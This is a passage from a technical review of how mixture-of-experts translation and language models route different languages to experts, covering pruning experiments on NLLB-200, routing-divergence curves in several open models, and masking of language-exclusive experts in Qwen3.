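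Koishekenov and colleagues translated the FLORES-200 development sentences and recorded two things about each expert *e*. The first, $\mathrm{top}_1(e)$, is the share of tokens for which it was the router's first choice. The second, $\mathrm{conf}(e)$, is its average routing weight on those tokens. They combined the two into a measure of importance:

$$\mathrm{imp}(e) = \mathrm{top}_1(e) \times \exp(\mathrm{conf}(e))$$

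Suppose one expert is the first choice for 20% of tokens with an average weight of 0.3, and another for 10% with an average weight of 0.8. Their importance scores are 0.27 and 0.22, so the first ranks higher. Multiplying frequency by the weight itself, instead of its exponential, would give 0.06 and 0.08 and reverse the order. Because the weight lies between 0 and 1, its exponential lies between 1 and 2.72, so frequency has the most influence on the score.

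The researchers compared this with simpler measures on 30 languages, each time removing 75% of the experts in every expert layer:

| How they ranked experts | Average chrF++ |
|---|---|
| No experts removed | 35.07 |
| Importance | 34.66 |
| First-choice frequency | 34.64 |
| First-choice frequency × average weight over all tokens | 34.01 |
| Frequency as first or second choice | 33.93 |
| First-choice frequency × confidence | 33.00 |
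| Dense model with 3.3 billion parameters | 34.06 |

Importance was only 0.02 points better than counting how often the router ranks each expert first, so the method keeps roughly the experts with the highest counts.

### Dividing the remaining experts among the layers

The simplest method keeps a fixed number of experts per layer, which can be the same in the encoder and decoder or larger in one of them. The researchers also tried a global threshold. They rescaled importance to sum to one in each layer, then kept the smallest group of top experts in each layer whose importance added up to a value θ, chosen to give the desired total number of experts. This method keeps fewer experts in layers where a few account for most of the importance, and more in layers where importance is spread evenly. A third method used separate thresholds and fixed totals for the encoder and decoder.

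With 384 of the 1,536 experts kept, the global threshold was the most accurate method. Its average score of 35.09 was within 0.02 points of the full model's. On average it kept 335 experts in the encoder and 49 in the decoder, or about 56 and 8 per layer, so routing for any one translation direction is evidently far more concentrated in the decoder. It kept fewer decoder experts for very low-resource target languages (36 to 44) than for high-resource ones (64 to 70), which agrees with what Elbayad and colleagues found in the smaller model.

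This difference between the encoder and decoder makes the heatmaps harder to interpret. Cosine similarity tends to be higher where routing is more even, so part of the contrast between their late layers may reflect how concentrated the routing is.

For their main test, Koishekenov and colleagues returned to keeping a fixed number of experts per layer, because the global threshold requires a different amount of memory for each direction and more often produced overly long translations. They kept 36 experts in each encoder expert layer and 12 in each decoder expert layer, for a total of 288. The "80% pruning" in their results therefore removes 81% of the experts.

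### Translation with a fifth of the experts

The researchers chose the 288 experts in three ways, using statistics for each translation direction, for each language, or for all languages together. When they chose by language, the source language determined the encoder experts and the target language determined the decoder experts. They tested 53 languages in 2,756 directions and scored the translations with chrF++ and with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text into tokens the same way for every language.

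| Model | Experts | chrF++ | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NLLB-200 | 1,536 | 36.81 | 19.12 |
| Pruned by direction | 288 | 36.59 | 18.56 |
| Pruned by language | 288 | 36.61 | 18.50 |
| Pruned for all languages together | 288 | 35.34 | 16.03 |
| Dense model with 3.3 billion parameters | None | 35.81 | 17.71 |

Choosing the remaining experts separately for each language lowered chrF++ by only 0.2 points, while choosing the same number for all languages together lowered it by 1.5 points and made the model worse than the much smaller dense one. This is the study's best evidence for language-specific experts, because the pruned models are the same size and differ only in which experts remain.

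Pruning by language did as well as pruning by direction, so the best decoder experts for writing Korean seem to depend little on whether the source is French or Urdu. This means 202 sets of encoder experts and 202 sets of decoder experts can cover all 40,602 directions. Koishekenov and colleagues tested all of them and found that average chrF++ fell from 35.74 to 35.46. The change varied considerably between directions, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

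The loss from using one set of experts for all languages depended mainly on the target language. Translation into high-resource languages lost about two points of chrF++, compared with less than half a point for very low-resource ones, possibly because high-resource languages have more experts of their own. An expert that is essential for one language but little used by the other 52 would rank low in an average over all of them. However, on the development sentences, removing half of all experts using the combined statistics caused no loss, so this problem appears only with heavier pruning.

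spBLEU seems to have dropped more because some pruned models translated a sentence correctly and then repeated or paraphrased it, or invented further sentences. chrF++ barely penalises such additions. When the researchers appended a second copy to each French translation, spBLEU fell by 47% but chrF++ by only 13%. They suspect that pruning sometimes removes experts that help produce the end-of-sentence marker. That marker occurs only once per sentence, so a measure based on frequency could easily miss these experts.

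### How far languages use the same experts

Koishekenov and colleagues then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the sets of experts they had kept for 12 directions between English, French, Asturian (a Romance language of northern Spain), Urdu and Korean. They had kept a quarter of the experts in each stack, 192 of 768.

In the decoder, translation directions with the same target language shared 68 to 87% of their experts when that language was not English, while directions with different targets shared 13 to 39%. When the target was English, the overlap was 55 to 70%, so the source language had more influence on the choice of experts. English uses many experts at similar rates, so small changes in frequency can probably move an expert across the cut-off.

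In the encoder, two directions with the same source language shared 100% of their experts, whatever the target, which confirms that the encoder does not respond to the target language. Directions with different source languages shared 33 to 48%.

| Languages | Encoder overlap | Decoder overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu and Korean | 48% | 30–37% |
| French and Asturian | 45% | 31–39% |
| English and French | 42% | 16–22% |
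| English and Korean | 33% | 13–16% |

Two random sets of 192 experts out of 768 would overlap by about 14% on average. All the encoder overlaps are far above this, but English and Korean share no more decoder experts than random sets would. "Language-specific" therefore fairly describes the decoder for this pair, while the encoder contains many language-shared experts.

How closely two languages are related explains only part of the pattern. French and Asturian are closely related and overlap more than most pairs, but Urdu and Korean are unrelated and overlap about as much. Urdu and Korean both usually put the verb at the end of a clause, which may be relevant, but five languages are too few to tell.

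The researchers also grouped the languages by how important each of the 768 decoder experts was for each language. Russian fell close to Belarusian, and French to Portuguese and Asturian. Cantonese, Korean and Japanese formed another group, although they belong to three different families. The same analysis of the encoder gave less clear groups.

The overlaps combine all six expert layers in a stack, so they cannot show directly whether languages share the early decoder, but they give some reason to doubt it. If each language used 32 experts per decoder layer, the same 32 as every other language in the first layer and a random 32 in each of the other five, the overall overlap would be about 23%, well above the figure for English and Korean. The released model may therefore separate some languages earlier in the decoder than the smaller model's heatmaps suggest. However, the thresholds allow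 the number of experts to vary by layer, and a shared first layer that kept only a few would hardly affect the overall overlap.

### Experts that are sufficient but may not be necessary

A heatmap shows which experts the router chooses, but not whether the choice affects translation. Two experts could have learned nearly the same function, so that sending French to one and Korean to the other made no difference. Pruning tests this by removing experts, which forces the router to send tokens to the remaining ones. If those cannot replace the removed experts, translation gets worse.

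The results suggest that many experts can replace one another. Koishekenov and colleagues ranked experts by how often each was a token's first choice and removed 75% of them with the global threshold. The remaining experts had been the first choice for about 69% of tokens, so nearly a third of tokens in a typical expert layer lost their first choice, yet average chrF++ fell by only 0.04 points. Training may have contributed to this tolerance. Meta's researchers had switched off expert outputs at random for a fraction of tokens during training, so NLLB-200 had already learned to work without some experts.

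The study therefore shows that a small set of experts is enough for a language, but not that the language needs each of them. Two further tests would help: removing only a language's most important experts, or translating into French with the experts chosen for Korean. In one of Tourni and Naskar's models, a swap like the second test made Japanese translation collapse, but their router had been trained to choose experts by task. Chen and colleagues later ran a version of the first test on an open language model, switching off its language-exclusive experts in separate groups of layers.

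## Four open language models compared on parallel text

NLLB-200 learned only to translate, whereas most language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of ordinary text, which rarely pairs a sentence with its translation. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Bandarkar and colleagues tested whether routing in such models also goes from language-specific to shared and back. They ran the same sentences in different languages through Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE.

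They compared English with 12 other languages: French, Chinese, Modern Standard Arabic, Hindi, Bengali, Persian, Thai, Serbian, Lithuanian, Assamese, Odia and Bambara. These languages use eight scripts, and the amount of text available online ranges from vast for some to little for Bambara. Bambara is spoken mainly in Mali, and all four models score little better than chance on reading comprehension in it. OLMoE's training text was almost entirely English. The developers of the other three models emphasise their multilingual abilities, so those models were presumably trained on a good deal of text in other languages.

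### From routing weights to a curve

For each FLORES-200 sentence, the researchers recorded every token's routing weights over all the experts in a layer. They then averaged the weights over the sentence. If sentence *i* has $L_i$ tokens and token *t* has routing weights $p_{i,t}$, the average is

$$q_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} p_{i,t}$$

They compared this average with that of the English version, using the entropy-normalised divergence *D*, and took the mean over all *N* sentences:

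$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\bigl(q_i^{\text{English}},\, q_i^{\text{other}}\bigr)$$

This gives one number per language and layer. Plotting it across layers shows where a language's routing differs most from that of English. The researchers considered using only the last token of each sentence, as studies of hidden states sometimes do, but rejected this because routing changes too much from token to token, depending on part of speech and position.

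Because divergence is computed from sentence averages, a low value means that two languages use the same experts overall, but they may use them for different words. If a layer sent English nouns to expert 1 and English verbs to expert 2, and did the reverse in French, the averages could be identical. The study also gives no baseline, such as the divergence between two English paraphrases, which would not be zero either. The shape of the curve and the differences between languages are therefore more informative than the curve's height.

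### The U-shaped curve and its exceptions

In general, divergence from English starts high, falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the output, forming a U.

| Model | Parameters | Divergence from English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31 billion | Clearest U-shape, visible for all 12 languages |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | Clear U-shape, but higher at the start than at the end |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 42 billion | U-shape only if the first two layers are left out |
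| OLMoE | 7 billion | Clear U-shape only for French and Chinese |

Phi-3.5-MoE sends every language to the same few experts in its first layer, so the languages hardly diverge there. Bandarkar and colleagues could not explain this, though they suggest that training may have balanced the load across experts very poorly. Meta's heatmaps also showed little difference between languages in the first decoder layer.

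OLMoE shows the U-shape only for French and Chinese, the two languages in the sample that it can process reasonably well. They have little in common in script or grammar. If the U-shape came only from the way the researchers measured divergence, it should appear for the other ten languages too. Its absence there suggests that a model develops shared routing for a language as it learns to process it.

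The researchers connect the curve to earlier work on dense models, which found that the first layers convert text into a representation largely shared between languages and the last layers convert it back. A router receives only a token's hidden state, so similar hidden states should lead to similar experts. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, found some evidence of this link using questions with either foreign words inserted into English grammar or English words inserted into foreign grammar. When a question's hidden states were closer to those of the all-English version, its routing tended to be closer too, with a correlation of 0.70 across examples from three mixture-of-experts models. However, they averaged routing similarity over all layers, so their result cannot show whether the link is stronger in the middle layers.

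Subject matter has the opposite effect on the curve. Bandarkar and colleagues compared English text about mathematics or medicine with the English FLORES sentences and found that routing differed most in the middle layers, although the pattern was weaker than for languages. This suggests that routing in the middle layers depends more on content than on language. Some of the difference may be due to format, because the mathematical and medical texts were instructions and answers, while FLORES consists of ordinary prose.

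### Could the measure create the early rise?

Normalising for entropy can make small differences look large when routing weights are nearly even. Suppose a layer's average weights over four experts are 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 in English, and 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.28 in another language. The plain divergence is only 0.0015, but the normalised divergence is 0.66, close to the 0.74 for English and Bengali in the earlier made-up layer. Since entropy is generally highest near the input, normalising could exaggerate the left side of the U.

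A small difference in weights can still send two languages to different experts. If every token had exactly these weights and the layer used one expert per token, all English tokens would go to expert 1 and all tokens of the other language to expert 4. But if the weights varied from token to token, both languages might use all four experts at similar rates. The normalised figure alone does not show which case applies.

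Other measures also show less similar routing in the early layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B than in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues used similarity based on plain Jensen–Shannon divergence, Zheng and colleagues used the overlap between sets of experts, and Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, used cosine similarity between Hebrew and English. Cosine similarity has the opposite bias when routing is nearly even. The early rise in Qwen3 is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of normalisation.

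Bar Joseph and colleagues report an early drop in routing similarity only for Qwen3, so the pattern may not be general. They also tested Nemotron-3-Nano, a 32-billion-parameter Nvidia model that combines 23 mixture-of-experts layers with attention layers and Mamba layers, which process sequences differently. Its routing also diverged most near the output. Khandelwal and colleagues likewise place language specialisation mainly in the final layers, and their experiments with further training help to explain why this differs from the Qwen3 result.

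The evidence for the late rise in divergence is stronger. Routing is more concentrated near the output, and the normalised measure tends to understate separation there, but it still shows the languages diverging.

### Routing and reading comprehension

The languages with the deepest U-shapes are generally those the models understand best. Bandarkar and colleagues measured understanding with Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions about FLORES passages. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing gives about 25%. The models do little better than that on Bambara, and its divergence from English stays high through all the layers.

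In OLMoE, the correlation between divergence from English and Belebele accuracy was between −0.95 and −0.80 in every middle layer. In GPT-OSS-20B it was weaker, between −0.60 and −0.40, and the other two models fell in between. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with divergence accounts for 64 to 90% of the variation in accuracy in OLMoE and 16 to 36% in GPT-OSS-20B.

With only 12 languages, the weaker correlations are very uncertain. A correlation must be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so most of the GPT-OSS range is not significant. A measured correlation of −0.5, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.83 to 0.10. Similar values in neighbouring layers add little evidence, because every layer is tested on the same 12 languages.

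The relationship is strongest in OLMoE, the least multilingual model. OLMoE handles a few of the languages and hardly any of the rest, and such a sharp contrast can produce a strong correlation. In a model that handles most of the languages fairly well, accuracy varies less, and other influences on routing can hide the relationship. The stronger correlation in OLMoE therefore does not show that shared routing matters more there than in GPT-OSS.

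Because both measurements use the same passages, poor translations alone could produce some of the correlation. A poor FLORES translation can make the questions harder to answer and make routing diverge from English.

### What the amount of training data could explain

The most obvious common cause is the amount of training text in each language. A model trained on more French should answer questions in French better. It could also learn French hidden states that more closely resemble English ones, and its router would then send them to similar experts. Accuracy and shared routing would rise together even if the choice of experts contributed nothing to accuracy. Bandarkar and colleagues did not control for the amount of training data.

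They checked whether similarity between languages could explain the pattern. Related languages are routed more similarly, even in the middle layers. Bengali and Assamese diverge much less than Bengali and French, and Arabic in Latin letters diverges less from standard Arabic than Odia does from Serbian. French might therefore be routed similarly to English simply because the two languages share vocabulary and grammar.

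To test whether relatedness to English explained the pattern, the researchers measured divergence from Chinese, French or another high-resource language instead. If relatedness were the main cause, using Chinese as the reference should have changed the order of the languages considerably. The plots stayed very similar, with slightly weaker trends, so the researchers concluded that relatedness explains only a small part of the pattern, though they did not quantify that part.

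This check cannot rule out training data as the cause, because Chinese and French are also high-resource languages. If plenty of training text brings languages closer together, high-resource languages should be close to one another whichever of them is the reference. The curves should also become flatter when the reference is a low-resource language, and the researchers found that they did.

Changing the training data is a better test. Bar Joseph and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Nemotron further on text that was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. Hebrew and English routing became more similar in both models, and the average score on six Hebrew tasks rose by about one point in Qwen3 and 2.4 points in Nemotron. The training also changed the experts themselves, so these results don't show whether the new routing caused any of the improvement. Bandarkar and colleagues tested the effect of routing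 more directly by steering it without further training, which raised scores by one or two points.

### How few late experts serve other languages

The divergence curve shows that languages separate near the output, but not how many experts each one uses. To study this, Bandarkar and colleagues measured the entropy of each token's routing weights. Entropy fell much more steeply with depth for languages other than English, with a particularly large drop in the final layer. The curves differ considerably between models, but all four models show these broad trends.

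These figures are averages over single tokens, so they can be low even if a language uses many experts. The researchers also measured how consistent routing is within a sentence. They drew 500 random pairs of tokens from each sentence, calculated the Jaccard similarity between the sets of experts selected for the two tokens, and averaged the results.

In Phi-3.5-MoE, each token uses two of 16 experts, so the similarity for a pair of tokens can only be 0, one third or 1. Choosing experts at random would give an average of about 0.09. Routing was generally more consistent in other languages than in English, and the difference was much larger in the last layers. The lowest-resource languages had the highest consistency, while high-resource languages were closer to English but mostly still above it. The other models showed similar patterns.

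Together, the two results suggest that a small group of experts in the late layers handles most non-English text. The router assigns high probability to the experts it selects for each token, and it tends to select the same ones for the next token. English text can use a larger group of experts, which load balancing on mostly English text would encourage.

Bar Joseph and colleagues measured this more directly by adding up each expert's selections in a language and calculating the entropy of the totals. In the original Qwen3 model, the entropy was between 5 and 5.5 bits in most layers, equivalent to using 32 to 45 of the 128 experts equally. In the final layers it dropped sharply for Hebrew, while English remained spread over more experts. They found a similar drop for Hebrew in Nemotron and for Japanese in Qwen3. They attribute the narrowing to scarce training data, but Japanese is usually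 considered a high-resource language, so the narrowing does not seem to require extreme scarcity.

Tokenisation may account for some of the narrowing. Models often split words in other languages into more pieces than English words. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) counted 3.23 tokens per Lithuanian word and 1.28 per English word in translations by a later version of Qwen3-30B. Short fragments recur more often than whole words, and a recurring token may go to the same experts each time. This would raise consistency and concentrate the totals even if the router did not respond to language as such. Bar Joseph and colleagues also say that future work should control for tokenisation.

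### Lithuanian in newer models

Rasymas and Kvedaras extended the comparison to four models with 26 to 35 billion parameters and 64 to 256 experts per layer: the later Qwen3-30B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Google's Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai. The models routed English and Lithuanian text to experts similarly in the middle layers but differently in the first layers and especially the last ones. The basic pattern therefore appears in models from several developers, at least for Lithuanian.

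In the last layers, the eight experts selected most often for Lithuanian text received 55 to 72% of its selections, while the top eight for English received 19 to 39%. If all experts were selected equally often, any eight would receive 3 to 12.5%, depending on the model. The Lithuanian and English figures come from separate samples of 5,000 Wikipedia articles per language, so differences in content may contribute to the gap.

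To test the effect of losing these experts, the researchers also removed a quarter of the experts in every layer, choosing those with the lowest importance scores on a sample of text. An expert scored highly if, on the tokens it received, the router gave it a large weight and its output was large. When the sample was English, Belebele accuracy fell by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian. With a Lithuanian sample, Lithuanian accuracy fell on average only three points more than English accuracy, and English accuracy was never significantly lower than with the English sample.

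The two samples nevertheless led to similar choices. When both came from the same kind of text, 90 to 94% of the remaining experts were the same, compared with about three quarters under random selection. The damage to Lithuanian therefore depended on relatively few experts. The experts removed using the English sample had received 20.2% of Lithuanian selections and 13.6% of English ones. Depending on the model, each of the last layers lost an average of 0.86 to 2.88 of the eight experts most used for Lithuanian.

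The early layers seem to matter just as much. The loss of Lithuanian accuracy correlated most strongly with the share of Lithuanian routing removed in the first layers (rank correlation 0.87). But routing shares do not fully predict the damage. In one test, the later Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the Lithuanian questions fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, about chance, although the removed experts had handled only slightly more Lithuanian than English and were spread evenly over the layers.

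High-resource languages seem to depend less on experts that an English sample would miss. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, used English text to choose which experts to remove from GPT-OSS-20B. With moderate pruning, performance held up in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. With heavier pruning, performance fell faster than when they chose experts using text in the language being tested. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) also reports that the experts worth keeping for translation overlap far more between languages than they would by chance.

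These results fit Bandarkar and colleagues' finding that high-resource languages share more of their routing with English. Lithuanian accounts for only 0.17% of the text in a recent web archive, compared with 42.6% for English. However, the contrast between the languages is only indirect evidence, because the pruning studies used different methods and Salim and colleagues did not measure routing by language.

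### The missing evidence from larger models

No one appears to have published a comparison of routing by language in the largest open models, such as DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, or in GPT-OSS-120B. The largest general-purpose language model with such evidence seems to be Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 42 billion parameters. Park and colleagues tested the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on mixed-language questions, but they examined only its answers, not its routing.

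The result of such a comparison is hard to predict. If a larger model has more experts per layer, load balancing leaves more room for small languages to have their own experts. A larger model may also understand low-resource languages better, and in the four models that Bandarkar and colleagues studied, better understanding was associated with more sharing in the middle layers. Both effects could occur together, with more separation near the input and output and more sharing in the middle. GPT-OSS-120B would be a convenient test because Salim and colleagues expect methods developed on the 20-billion-parameter version to need few changes for the larger one.

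## Switching off language-exclusive experts in Qwen3

Rasymas and Kvedaras removed experts from every layer at once, so they could not separate the roles of early, middle and late layers. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues switched off a language's exclusive experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B in one group of layers at a time. They then checked whether the model could still solve problems in that language and still answered in it.

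### Which experts count as exclusive

The researchers ran the 900 Belebele questions through the model in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Swahili, and counted how often the router selected each expert. In every layer, they listed the 15 experts, out of 128, that each language used most. For each expert *e* on a language's list, they calculated that language's share of the expert's summed use:

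$$w_s(e) = \frac{f_s(e)}{\sum_{r} f_r(e)}$$

Here $f_s(e)$ is the activation frequency of expert *e* in language *s*, and the sum covers all ten languages. If the share exceeds 40%, the expert is exclusive to that language.

If an expert served all ten languages equally, each would account for 10% of its use, so the 40% threshold is four times an even share. Because the threshold is below half, an expert can count as exclusive to two languages at once, for example if Chinese and Japanese each accounted for 45% of its use.

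Nearly all the languages have many exclusive experts in the early and late layers and very few in the middle. This matches the pattern Bandarkar and colleagues found with a different measure.

The counts by resource level are less clear. Chen and colleagues class English and Chinese as dominant, languages such as French and Japanese as high-resource, and Bengali and Swahili as low-resource. According to their main text, dominant languages have the most exclusive experts. But in their appendix, which adds up each language's exclusive experts over all layers, low-resource languages have the most. The abstract also describes low-resource languages as more dependent on exclusive experts. They do not explain the discrepancy. The appendix seems more reliable because it gives a total for each language, but the uncertainty matters for the masking experiment, where a language with more exclusive experts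 loses more of them.

Other definitions give very different counts. Bar Joseph and colleagues compared only Hebrew and English in Qwen3 and classified 28 of 128 experts as Hebrew-specific, 44 as English-specific and 56 as shared. For each expert number, they averaged their index across all layers, although expert 5 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 5 in the next. Their figures therefore do not describe a typical layer or the whole model, and cannot be used to determine which languages have the most exclusive experts.

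### How the masking works

Chen and colleagues switch off an expert by setting its router score to −10⁹, which keeps it out of the top eight. The router then selects the expert with the next-highest score, so masking, like pruning, tests whether the remaining experts can replace the missing ones.

The researchers masked one language's exclusive experts at a time, in layers 0–4, 22–26 or 43–47, and then tested the model in that language and seven others. A language can have at most 15 exclusive experts per layer, so a mask removes at most 75 of the 640 experts (12%) in a group of five layers.

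### Early masking and mathematics

The main test was MGSM, a set of 250 school-level maths problems translated into several languages. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in each language with that language's exclusive experts masked.

| Language | No masking | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 93.2 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
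| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 88.8 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| Japanese | 85.6 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 76.4 |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 30.4 |
| Reported average | 84.5 | 73.1 | 83.6 | 78.4 |

Early masking lowered scores the most, but Bengali and Swahili account for 86% of the total drop. Scores in the other six languages fell by about two points on average. With only 250 problems per language, a change of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

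The reported average for late masking does not match the individual language scores in the appendix, which average 80.1. Most of the gap comes from Bengali and Swahili, for which Chen and colleagues report a combined score of 46.4, although the individual scores average 53.4. Late masking considerably reduced performance in these languages, whichever figure is right.

Masking the exclusive experts of one low-resource language also lowered accuracy in the other. Masking Bengali's early experts lowered Swahili accuracy from 54.8% to 34.4%, and masking Swahili's lowered Bengali accuracy from 84.8% to 72.8%. Neither mask changed accuracy in any of the other six languages by more than 2.4 points, so the masks did not damage the model's mathematical ability in general. However, those six languages may rarely use the masked experts, in which case masking them would have little effect whatever the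 experts do.

### Late masking and the language of the answer

Chen and colleagues also measured language consistency, the percentage of answers in the intended language. Early and middle masking hardly changed the average on MGSM, but late masking reduced it from 90.9% to 56.9%.

The researchers repeated the test with FLORES-200, asking the model to write each sentence in a specified language. The table shows consistency in each language before and after they masked that language's late experts.

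| Language | MGSM, no masking | MGSM, late masking | FLORES, no masking | FLORES, late masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 88.0 | 3.6 | 90.8 | 13.1 |
| German | 86.0 | 12.4 | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Bengali | 97.6 | 24.8 | 99.6 | 46.4 |
| Japanese | 74.8 | 50.8 | 99.6 | 73.7 |
| Swahili | 90.8 | 85.6 | 99.1 | 82.1 |
| Chinese | 95.2 | 89.2 | 99.4 | 65.7 |
| Spanish | 95.6 | 90.4 | 93.6 | 85.6 |
| English | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
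| Average | 90.9 | 56.9 | 97.2 | 60.9 |

The effect is clearest in French. After late masking, only 3.6% of answers to the French maths problems were in French, yet the model solved 85.6% of the problems, so it could evidently still interpret the questions. The answers often switched to a dominant or closely related language, which does not affect whether a numerical solution is correct.

In some FLORES tests, the source and target languages were the same, so the model only had to repeat the sentence, yet consistency still fell sharply. This is good evidence that the problem lies in producing the language, since the words the model needed were already in the prompt.

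English may be unaffected because it is the model's default. If the experts that favour French are masked, the remaining ones may favour English, but if the English experts are masked, the remaining ones don't favour any other language more strongly than English. English tokens also use a wider range of experts than tokens in other languages, so masking a few may remove a smaller share of the experts they use. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

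Consistency may also exaggerate how much the model's ability to write a language depends on the masked experts. If masking switches the first few words of an answer from French to English, the rest will probably be in English too, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. A small change in the probabilities of the first few words could therefore change the language of the whole answer. Scoring single tokens after a given French opening would show whether the model could still continue in French.

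The effect was mostly limited to the masked language. In the main results, masking the late experts of other languages changed a language's average consistency by no more than 0.2 points. The appendix includes an exception not visible in these averages, in which masking German's late experts reduced Chinese consistency on MGSM from 95.2% to 68.4% and Swahili consistency from 90.8% to 80.0%. Neither language lost consistency in the corresponding FLORES test, so the cause is unclear.

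### Do early experts understand and late experts choose the language?

Chen and colleagues conclude that language-exclusive experts in early layers help the model understand a language, while those in late layers help it produce the right language. When the early experts were masked, the model repeatedly misread or distorted the conditions of problems but still answered in the right language. Masking the late experts for French and German changed the language of the answers but barely affected accuracy, which fits the conclusion about late experts.

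Swahili fits this pattern less well, since late masking cut its accuracy by 24.4 points but its consistency by only 5.2. Most answers were still in Swahili, but many more were wrong, so the late experts must do more than choose the output language. The model may need them to write out its reasoning in Swahili, and errors in that reasoning could lead to wrong answers. It would avoid this difficulty in languages where it switches to English.

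A second test of understanding used XQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a passage. Early masking lowered the average score across five languages from 61.4 to 58.3, while middle masking raised it by 0.4 points and late masking lowered it by about half a point.

| Language | No masking | Early masking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.7 | 63.4 | −0.3 |
| Greek | 62.9 | 53.9 | −9.0 |
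| English | 67.4 | 62.4 | −5.0 |
| Russian | 54.5 | 54.9 | +0.4 |
| Turkish | 58.5 | 57.1 | −1.4 |

Chen and colleagues call the overall loss substantial and say it confirms that early exclusive experts are essential for understanding. The scores support this for Greek, and to some extent for English, but not for Arabic or Russian. Greek, Russian and Turkish were not among the ten languages originally used to define exclusivity, so the researchers presumably recalculated it for this test.

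"Understanding" in these layers could also mean something as basic as recognising words. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes individual experts in layer 4 of Qwen3-30B-A3B that respond to patterns such as fragments in the middle of scientific terms, the endings of Irish surnames and common multi-word phrases. If early experts mainly combine fragments into words and phrases, masking them would do the most damage in languages whose words the model splits into many pieces. The model could then misread a problem because it failed to recognise the words, even if its later processing of meaning was intact.

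Errors in early layers can also spread further. A distorted hidden state from layer 4 passes through 43 more layers, while one from layer 47 goes almost directly to next-token prediction. Early masking might therefore reduce accuracy more than late masking, even if both removed equally important experts.

The damage from masking early experts can depend on which ones are masked, not just how many. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3, gave a perplexity of 59.86 on English text, compared with 8.71 after removing three other experts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues' early masks probably did not include these three experts, since performance in most of the other languages would then have suffered too.

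### Middle masking removes very little

Chen and colleagues treat the small effect of middle masking as causal evidence that the middle layers are language-agnostic. The experiment provides little support for this because the middle layers contain few exclusive experts to mask. If the middle mask removes two experts and the early mask removes 50, we would expect the early mask to do more damage even if every expert mattered equally.

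Few experts are exclusive to one language, which is evidence that languages share experts, but masking the exclusive ones adds little further evidence. Masking middle-layer experts lowered Swahili accuracy from 54.8% to 48.0%, but this drop is hard to interpret because masking the early-layer experts of English or Chinese lowered Swahili accuracy by about as much.

A fair comparison would mask equal numbers of experts at each depth and also mask random experts from the same layers. Chen and colleagues report no such control. They could also have masked the experts that Swahili uses most in the middle layers, whether or not other languages use them. If languages share experts in those layers, this should harm several languages.

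Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used a matched control in a later release of the same model. They asked the model factual questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that received more weight in the languages where it answered correctly. They excluded the first and last six layers, experts that the model used heavily for many questions, and differences due to a language's usual routing. This left an average of 17 experts per question.

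| Experts switched off | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Those linked to the question | 35.5% |
| Those linked to a different question | 7.4% |
| The same number of random experts | 4.4% |

Switching off a few experts can therefore do a lot of harm if they are well chosen, but does little if they are picked at random outside the first and last layers. Chen and colleagues' middle-layer result resembles the random control. It suggests that the few exclusive experts in those layers are not essential for the maths problems, but it does not show that the middle layers as a whole treat languages alike.

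Matching the number of experts may still not be enough. Because low-resource languages concentrate their tokens on fewer experts, masking ten experts could affect many more Bengali tokens than English ones. A stricter control would match the share of expert selections that each mask removes.

Even the number of times an expert is selected is an imperfect measure of how much it contributes. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's output into many features. For each active feature, they calculated how much each of the eight selected experts contributed. In layer 30, the largest contributor supplied 51% of the positive contribution on average, and the smallest only 0.5%. The routing weights were much more even, ranging from 23% to 7%. The other two layers showed the same pattern.

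Chen and colleagues count all eight selections equally, so they may label an expert exclusive to a language even if it contributes little to processing that language. This could make some masks look larger than they are.

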